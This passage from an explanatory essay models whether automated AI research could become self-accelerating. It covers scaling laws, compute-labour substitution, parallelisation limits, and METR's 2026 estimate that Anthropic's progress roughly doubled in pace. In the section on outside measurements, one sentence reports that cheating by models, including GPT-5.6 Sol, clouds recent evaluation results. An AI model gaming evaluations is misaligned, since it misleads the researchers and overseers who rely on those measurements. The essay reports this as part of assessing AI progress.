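| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 90 | 990 |
| 2 | 1,080 | 10 | 81 | 99 |
| 3 | 180 | 100 | 73 | 10 |

About 88% of the ideas that pass all three stages are good. The tests use 38,800 units in total, compared with a million if every idea got the largest test. The search loses 27 of the 100 good ideas, which may be acceptable if there are plenty of other good ones.

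The calculation assumes that a bad idea has the same 10% chance of passing at every stage, but real errors often have a shared cause. An optimiser that helps all small models could pass the first two stages easily and fail only at full size. Conversely, the first stage would discard almost every method that helps only large models, so later stages would never test them.

Another approach is to look for a trend. Researchers train models of several sizes and fit a scaling law, an equation for how results change with size. They then use it to predict the results of a larger run. Wen, Hall and colleagues did this for optimiser settings. They tuned every setting on small models, identified those whose best values changed with size, and tuned only those in the next group of experiments. They used the results from 12 combinations of model size and data to predict the best settings for a model with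 1.2 billion parameters. The law worked well when they checked it with a full search for AdamW at that size, which lowered the model's prediction error by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

This takes a series of runs for each method instead of one, and the prediction becomes less reliable the further it goes, because small errors in the trend compound. If a method's advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in compute, it grows about 11-fold by the time a run is a million times as large. If the factor is 1.7, it grows about 24-fold. A researcher might not be able to tell these two trends apart in small experiments.

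The best-known failure of this kind affected the whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used a scaling law to work out how developers should divide a growing compute budget between larger models and more data. They recommended too little data, partly because their models were small and partly because they left some parameters out of their count. The mistake wasted little compute within the range they had tested but more in larger runs, and researchers at DeepMind did not correct it until 2022. Gundlach and colleagues credit the corrected balance of size and data with a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

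Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve such extrapolations. Automated researchers could do some of that work, and better predictions would make all their later experiments more useful. But they would still have to train some large models to check the new predictions.

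## Compute, waiting time and parallel work as limits on speed

Extra researchers don't supply the chips or the months of waiting that large training runs need. But AI could increase the number of researchers enormously. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Even 2 million would be hundreds of times as many researchers as the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power than today's, and that the chips running them are used for nothing else.

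### Replacing compute with labour

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula in which σ stays constant. For research compute K and research labour L, it gives the effective research effort F:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

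Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and compute stays at 1. With labour also at 1, F is 1 whatever the elasticity. The table shows how F changes as labour grows.

| σ | F with labour at 100 | F with labour at 10,000 | Highest possible F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

A hundred times as many researchers achieve only about twice as much if σ is 0.5, but 30 times as much if σ is 2. Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on F, but the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. It is 512 when σ is 0.9, so a compute bottleneck could still allow a very large speed-up.

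Whitfill and Wu put F into the growth equation in place of research labour. With hardware fixed and research fully automated, the conditions for explosive growth are then:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r · (1−γ) must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that improvements become easier to find as software gets better.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a human workforce of constant size would then be enough to produce an explosion.

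These conditions describe long-run growth, and the early stages can differ. In the example with σ at 2, a 1% increase in labour at first raises F by only 0.5%. Once labour reaches 100, the same percentage increase raises F by 0.91%. If r is 1.39, the average of the estimates for AI research, progress would slow until the workforce had grown about 6.6-fold and then accelerate. A company that measured its progress just after automation could wrongly conclude that the loop was stalling.

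### Spending at four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per employee. Wages rose greatly relative to the price of compute over this period, and compute per employee rose even faster. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

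A second version of the model counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs rather than units of compute, because useful experiments may have to grow as the largest models do. This lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values aren't possible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

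The same spending can support both answers. In an invented example, wages and staff numbers stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the largest training runs use a hundred times as much compute. The company also buys a hundred times as much compute for research. Measured in units of compute, the price has fallen tenfold and the quantity has risen a hundredfold, so σ is 2. But one experiment at the largest scale now costs ten times as much, and the company runs as many of them as before. It has not replaced any of them with labour, so σ is 0.

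The data are too thin to choose between the two versions. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 come from DeepMind. The staff counts include people who don't do research. Some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips the companies were using.

The measure of research compute is the weakest part of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. A news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. The first version of their estimate may therefore reflect the growth of training runs more than any decision about how to do research. In the second version, the fixed ratio makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, even though the estimate depends on changes in that number.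 Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The second version always gave values close to zero or below it. The first gave 1.49 for the years from 2020, but with a standard error of 0.67, so values below 1 can't be excluded. It gave 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and, with equal weights, would limit F to about 325.

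AI companies know how they divided their compute between experiments and training each year, and those figures could settle part of this by replacing the assumed ratio. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. A company could, for example, give some research teams more compute and others more AI researchers, then compare their progress.

The two versions would also differ less if researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand of them in place of one full-size experiment. But in the model, this advantage changes the conditions for an explosion only if it keeps growing. More efficient algorithms alone don't increase this advantage, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

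### Waiting for a training run

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a training run to finish. Suppose developing a new model takes six months, and a training run that nobody can shorten takes up three of those months. If automated researchers did everything else instantly, the cycle would still take three months, so they could at most double the pace.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a general rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, to scientific research. If a share f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

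1 / (1 − f + f/S)

When f is one half, making that half 100 times as fast makes the whole 1.98 times as fast. The table shows the same figure for σ at 0.5, because the two formulas are identical at that value. To make a six-month cycle ten times as fast, developers would have to cut the training run to 18 days or less, however quickly they did everything else. Duraisamy acknowledges that the rule assumes the slow part stays the same.

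Amdahl's law limits the number of cycles in a year, but not how much each one achieves. Ord examines this distinction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that software quality A starts at 1 and each three-month cycle adds A² to it. A rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, so the software becomes 1,806 times better in a year. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after three months. With a fixed cycle time, A stays finite, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date. But a 1,806-fold gain in a year would still be an intelligence explosion.

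Ord proves that A becomes infinite in a finite time only if the gains add up to infinity and the cycle times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The gains don't have to grow, since adding 1 to A in every cycle is enough if the cycles shorten fast enough.

An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) meets both conditions. If computers double in speed every two years and AI systems running on them take over the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the doublings finish within four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't need to grow exponentially for this to happen. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the first thousand generations take 15 years,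 and the total time grows without limit as more generations are added.

The length of each cycle therefore needs to be measured separately. The doubling time can fall because cycles get shorter or because each cycle brings larger gains, but only shorter cycles can make growth reach infinity in a finite time. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report how long their cycles take, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. He also warns that nobody can tell from growth over a limited period whether cycles will keep getting shorter.

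Chan and colleagues describe two ways for AI companies to spend less time waiting for new pretraining runs. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and each round may take days or weeks. They can also use better training methods to reach a given level of capability with less training. It is unclear how much companies can gain from either approach.

A company can use a gain in training efficiency to finish training sooner or to get a better model, but it can't use the full gain for both. If new methods make training four times as efficient, the company can train a model as good as its last one in about three weeks instead of three months, but that model will be no better at research. The company could instead train for the full three months and get a much better model, or train for six weeks and get a somewhat better one.

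Repeatedly improving one model avoids this trade-off and could allow very fast progress between pretraining runs. But the improvements may run out, as Ord expects for an agent that rewrites only its scaffold.

Companies could also start a new training run every month without waiting for earlier ones to finish. New models would then arrive monthly, but the runs would have to share chips, and each model would still have to finish training before it could help design another. Outsiders might mistake the more frequent releases for a faster feedback loop.

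### Dividing research among millions

In the growth equation, the exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. The equation puts no limit on this speedup, so it implies that enough researchers could make any advance in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes with any number of today's engineers using today's tools, because the engineers would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

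Some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a project needs 100 one-day experiments in ten rounds of ten, and each round depends on the results of the last. One team running one experiment at a time needs 100 days. Ten teams need ten days, and a million teams would take just as long. Faster chips could shorten each experiment, and a better theory might remove some rounds, but teams beyond the first ten would save time only if they discovered a way to shorten the experiments or remove rounds.

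Coordination also limits speed, because researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from and combine one another's results. This is easier for AI systems in some ways, since a new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, without years of education, and can read every experiment log. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes and, as Si and colleagues found, to repeat the same research ideas. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, although today's AI teams are much less varied.

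He represents both limits with a ceiling on the number of researchers that current tools and methods can use productively. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the available workforce and this ceiling. In the formula above, this means the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the tools for dividing their work is zero. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. In the past the ceiling has usually been higher than the number of researchers available, because people were scarce, but a workforce that multiplies within months could reach it.

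The growth equation shows how quickly the ceiling would have to rise. The table uses the averaged exponents (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and first doubling time (4.5 months) from the earlier example. Its values are based on the assumption that the ceiling limits research from the start.

| Doublings of the ceiling for each doubling of software quality | Progress | Time for nine doublings of software quality |
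|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Accelerates as before | About 17 months |
| 0.85 | Accelerates more slowly | About 26 months |
| 0.72 | Stays steady | About 40 months |
| 0.5 | Stalls | About 111 months |

The first three rows match the three cases Trammell distinguishes. Past data on AI progress can't show which row is right, because they cover a period when the ceiling probably didn't matter. If r is below 1, progress stalls regardless of the ceiling. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has studied.

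Trammell proposes an experiment to test how many AI agents can work together before most of them duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number, and by how much. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Keeping the time short would help to separate the effect of duplication from the growing difficulty of the problem.

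Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He also points out that the ceiling applies to the number of researchers, not their quality. If AI systems become better researchers, for example by choosing more promising experiments, progress can speed up without a larger team.

### Tasks that resist automation

So far the examples have assumed that AI systems can do all the research. But some tasks may be hard to automate, and people would have to keep doing them at human speed. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI can accelerate a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

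In a simple model based on Amdahl's law, research can become at most ten times as fast if people still do 10% of the work. But that limit rises as AI systems take over more tasks. If the human share halves every year, the limit goes from 10 to 20 to 40, so progress can keep accelerating even though there is always a bottleneck. A task that nobody can ever automate would eventually stop the acceleration, but if it were only 1% of the work, research could first become nearly a hundred times as fast.

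Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a much more general model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They treat research as a network of fields, such as software and hardware, in which progress or automation in one field makes researchers in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result, as long as AI systems take over tasks quickly enough.

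Two fields can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. If λ = 1 and β = 1.5 for both software and hardware, r is 0.67 for each. When software quality doubles and hardware stays fixed, the automated workforce doubles, but further improvements become 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as hard to find, so the growth rate falls to 71% of what it was. If hardware performance doubles as well, the workforce is four times as large while improvements in each field are still only 2.8 times as hard to find, so both fields grow 1.41 times as fast as before. Better hardware also provides more compute for experiments, which eases the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

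Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The six-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, because growth can't become infinite unless cycle times shrink towards zero, and hardware cycles are particularly long. Chan and colleagues also point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

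Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements based partly on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who also developed the network model with Davidson, so the estimates are not independent support for that model. Forethought considers chip production the most likely of the three to keep accelerating, but it is also one of the slowest to get going because it depends on building factories.

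## What measured AI progress shows about the rate

Probabilities like Forethought's rest mostly on models and judgement, but AI companies have now automated enough of their own work to allow some direct measurements. The share of research that AI does is the easiest to measure. It is harder to measure how much this speeds up research, and harder still to tell whether the faster research produces AI systems that speed it up again.

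### How much of the research AI does

Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues. The AI systems' share of approved code had already passed 80% in May, up from low single digits in January 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projects far ahead from a few months of data, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first.

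The 26% also doesn't mean that Claude works alone. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that self-improvement will run away, points out that Anthropic's chart shows AI systems collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none fully autonomously.

In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, its models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam reports that over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July was no better than the period as a whole. He would have expected about four hours based on GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the gap is a good reason not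 to treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of research project that a model can manage alone.

If AI did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law implies that research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For a larger speed-up, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead.

### From individual productivity to the pace of research

Most evidence about that help concerns individual employees. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents make a researcher more than twice as productive. He assumes that the code is as good and concise as before, and some of his colleagues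 disagree with his conclusion.

The answer depends heavily on how much code contributes to a researcher's output. In a simple model, that output is C^s · W^(1−s), where C is the amount of code, W is all other work and s is the weight on code. If W stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output when s is one third, but raises it only 1.7-fold when s is one quarter.

Surveys give widely different estimates of how much AI speeds up work. The median answers in METR's (2026) survey were that AI tools made people three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use the tools for extra tasks that aren't worth much. Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier,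 with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that if AI really makes employees four times as productive, the company should be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to give them up for staff who do four hours' work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

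Even a real fourfold gain would not make progress four times as fast, because research also needs compute. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, four times the labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast, and twelve times the labour makes it 3.9 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed estimate of a company's overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, staffing and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and interviewed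 about fifteen employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions but acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

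The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on Epoch's index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If this also holds for AECI, time horizons double twice as often when scores rise twice as fast.

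| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

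The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test, because METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi concedes that without these models, someone could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

METR lists reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

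That last possibility matters most for an intelligence explosion. METR's main estimate compares two periods, so a single change to a faster steady pace would fit it as well as continuing acceleration would. Epoch AI's study of capability trends compares the two possibilities by fitting straight lines with at most one bend, as well as curves that steepen continuously. The two are hard to tell apart because there is only a year of data after the bend, and it includes few models.

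### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's compute use did grow, but it had also grown in earlier years. According to Rodriguez's account in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

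METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, a company moving at twice its old pace would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the guess. The employees METR interviewed said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

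Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need compute for their experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, since otherwise they would have had more ideas than they could test. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace, and labour accounts for only 55% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

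This objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments is a separate input. Whether it changes AI's share depends on how one assigns credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it more useful, AI was still the original cause. But a loop that speeds up only when a company adds chips can't produce an explosion through software alone.

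METR found no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, data, training compute or experimental compute would significantly hold back further progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding also covers only one year, and Anthropic's data could not have revealed an obstacle that appears only after research becomes much faster.

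### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed-up was twofold. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

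Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

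The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so nobody could have known in August which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The baselines also differ. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI help, while METR, in its main estimate, compared the recent rate of progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping a little.

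Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These figures could be early evidence that the pace is still rising. But METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5, so they could also be different estimates of the same acceleration.

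Anthropic's explanation of the faster progress has changed too. Its index was already rising faster by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, and the company then attributed this to advances by human researchers, according to hugobowne's summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The slope, hugobowne adds, reflects what went into building a model, not what the model will contribute to later research. If the newest internal models help researchers much more than earlier ones did, most of the effect will appear only in their successors.

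Earlier, in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and broad questions. Anthropic gave METR much better data for the later assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He also promised a report on the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

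### Measurements from outside the companies

Outsiders have looked for an acceleration in released models, most often using METR's time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* reports that these were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. This means the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to about three and a half.

Self-improvement probably didn't cause most of this change, because the change began when AI systems still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Companies can raise that fraction quickly while it is small, but it can't keep growing at the same rate for long.

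METR's time horizons can no longer show whether AI progress accelerated in 2026, partly because its tasks are too easy for the latest models. The test needs some tasks that a model can't do, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The confidence interval for its time horizon therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reports. METR (2026) found that its results were also becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, which slightly reduced the apparent acceleration. Cheating by models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, makes the newest results even harder to interpret.

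Revenue has no such ceiling. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he explains that this growth rate can rise even if no company speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

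Another approach is to count discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery (METR, *Notes*). Such counts measure useful results directly and don't depend on a company's benchmarks. But many more mathematical discoveries would not imply faster AI research, and public records omit algorithms that companies keep secret.

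### How strong the loop is

Even a reliable estimate that research has doubled in speed would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough to sustain it. The growth equation gives a simple version of the threshold that feedback would have to reach.

Suppose that AI multiplies the work of H human researchers by a factor u, so that effective research labour is E = H · u. Let ε be the percentage by which u rises when software quality A rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is then

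k = r · ε

where r is the returns to research effort. With a fixed number of researchers, progress accelerates if k is above 1 and slows if k is below 1. Under full automation, each doubling of A doubles the research labour, so ε is 1 and k equals r. Before then, k depends on how quickly u grows as software improves, not on how large u already is. A company whose researchers have been ten times as productive for years, with no further gain, has a k of zero.

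A loop with k below 1 still speeds up progress if the number of researchers keeps growing. For growth to stay steady, the growth of research labour must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If H grows at rate h and A at rate g, this means

β · g = λ · (h + ε · g)

and therefore

g = r · h / (1 − k)

Without the feedback loop, g would be r · h. The loop multiplies this steady rate of progress by 1 / (1 − k). When k is 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but it would still slow down if the company stopped hiring. A doubling of the pace, like the one METR estimates, therefore doesn't require a self-sustaining loop.

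Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is a strength of 1, the loop's current strength is about 0.1 to 0.2. In the equation above, a loop of that strength makes progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be without the loop. The table compares this with the speed-ups implied by METR's estimates, using the simple reading in which AI accounts for a given share of the increase.

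| Assumption about the speed-up from AI | Progress due to the loop | Implied k | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's estimate | 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 times |
| The pace doubled, half because of AI | 1.5 times as fast | 0.33 | 3 times |
| The pace doubled, 80% because of AI | 1.8 times as fast | 0.44 | 2.25 times |
| The pace tripled, 80% because of AI | 2.6 times as fast | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

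METR's assessment, which came out after Naam's essay, therefore suggests a considerably stronger loop than he estimated. The two estimates overlap only near the bottom of METR's range. If the pace rose 1.3-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the loop makes progress 1.24 times as fast, which is just inside Naam's range.

These values of k rest on the strong assumption that growth has already settled at its new steady rate. If people adopted much better coding tools all at once, u would jump and progress would be faster for a time, even if k were close to zero. A loop with k above 1 has no steady rate, but in its first year it could look much like the one in the third row. Telling these cases apart would take several more years at the old rate of progress, or perhaps a few months if the pace is rising quickly.

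Survey data give a rough independent check. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, an increase of 0.62 doublings in a year. If software efficiency tripled over the same year, the annual rate in earlier estimates for language models, it doubled 1.58 times. With r at 1.39, the average estimate for AI research, k is about 0.55. Anthropic's informal polls suggest a much stronger loop. The reported gain doubled in a few months, which would put k above 1 unless software quality rose more than 2.6-fold in that time. But METR considered these polls very weak evidence, and respondents to its own survey may also have overestimated their gains.

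METR's assessment also makes Naam's evidence about autonomy less important. AI works alone only on short tasks and often needs human help, which suggests that it can't yet run a research programme, but people at Anthropic seem to work much faster with AI as an assistant. Autonomy could become important later, when the remaining human work limits the pace. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. If his estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 also applied to fully automated research, r would have to be that low too, well below the range of estimates for AI research. If it applies only to today's methods, k could rise several-fold as AI takes over more of the work.

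Scarce compute is a stronger reason to doubt that software alone could sustain the loop. With Greenblatt's weights and a fixed number of chips, each value of k falls to 55% of the figure given here. Even under full automation, an r of 1.39 would then give a k of only 0.76. The result could differ if labour can replace compute more easily than his equation assumes, or if the true r is higher.

Before METR published its assessment, Chan and colleagues judged that "there is a coherent pathway to a software-driven intelligence explosion" and that this pathway fits the existing evidence, but they thought productivity gains were still below the threshold. They cite some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems will be able to automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

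METR's results support the judgement that the gains are growing, but they don't show how close the threshold is. To estimate that, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, an outside analyst could check Tadepalli's objection and see how much of the faster progress would remain if a company stopped adding staff and chips.
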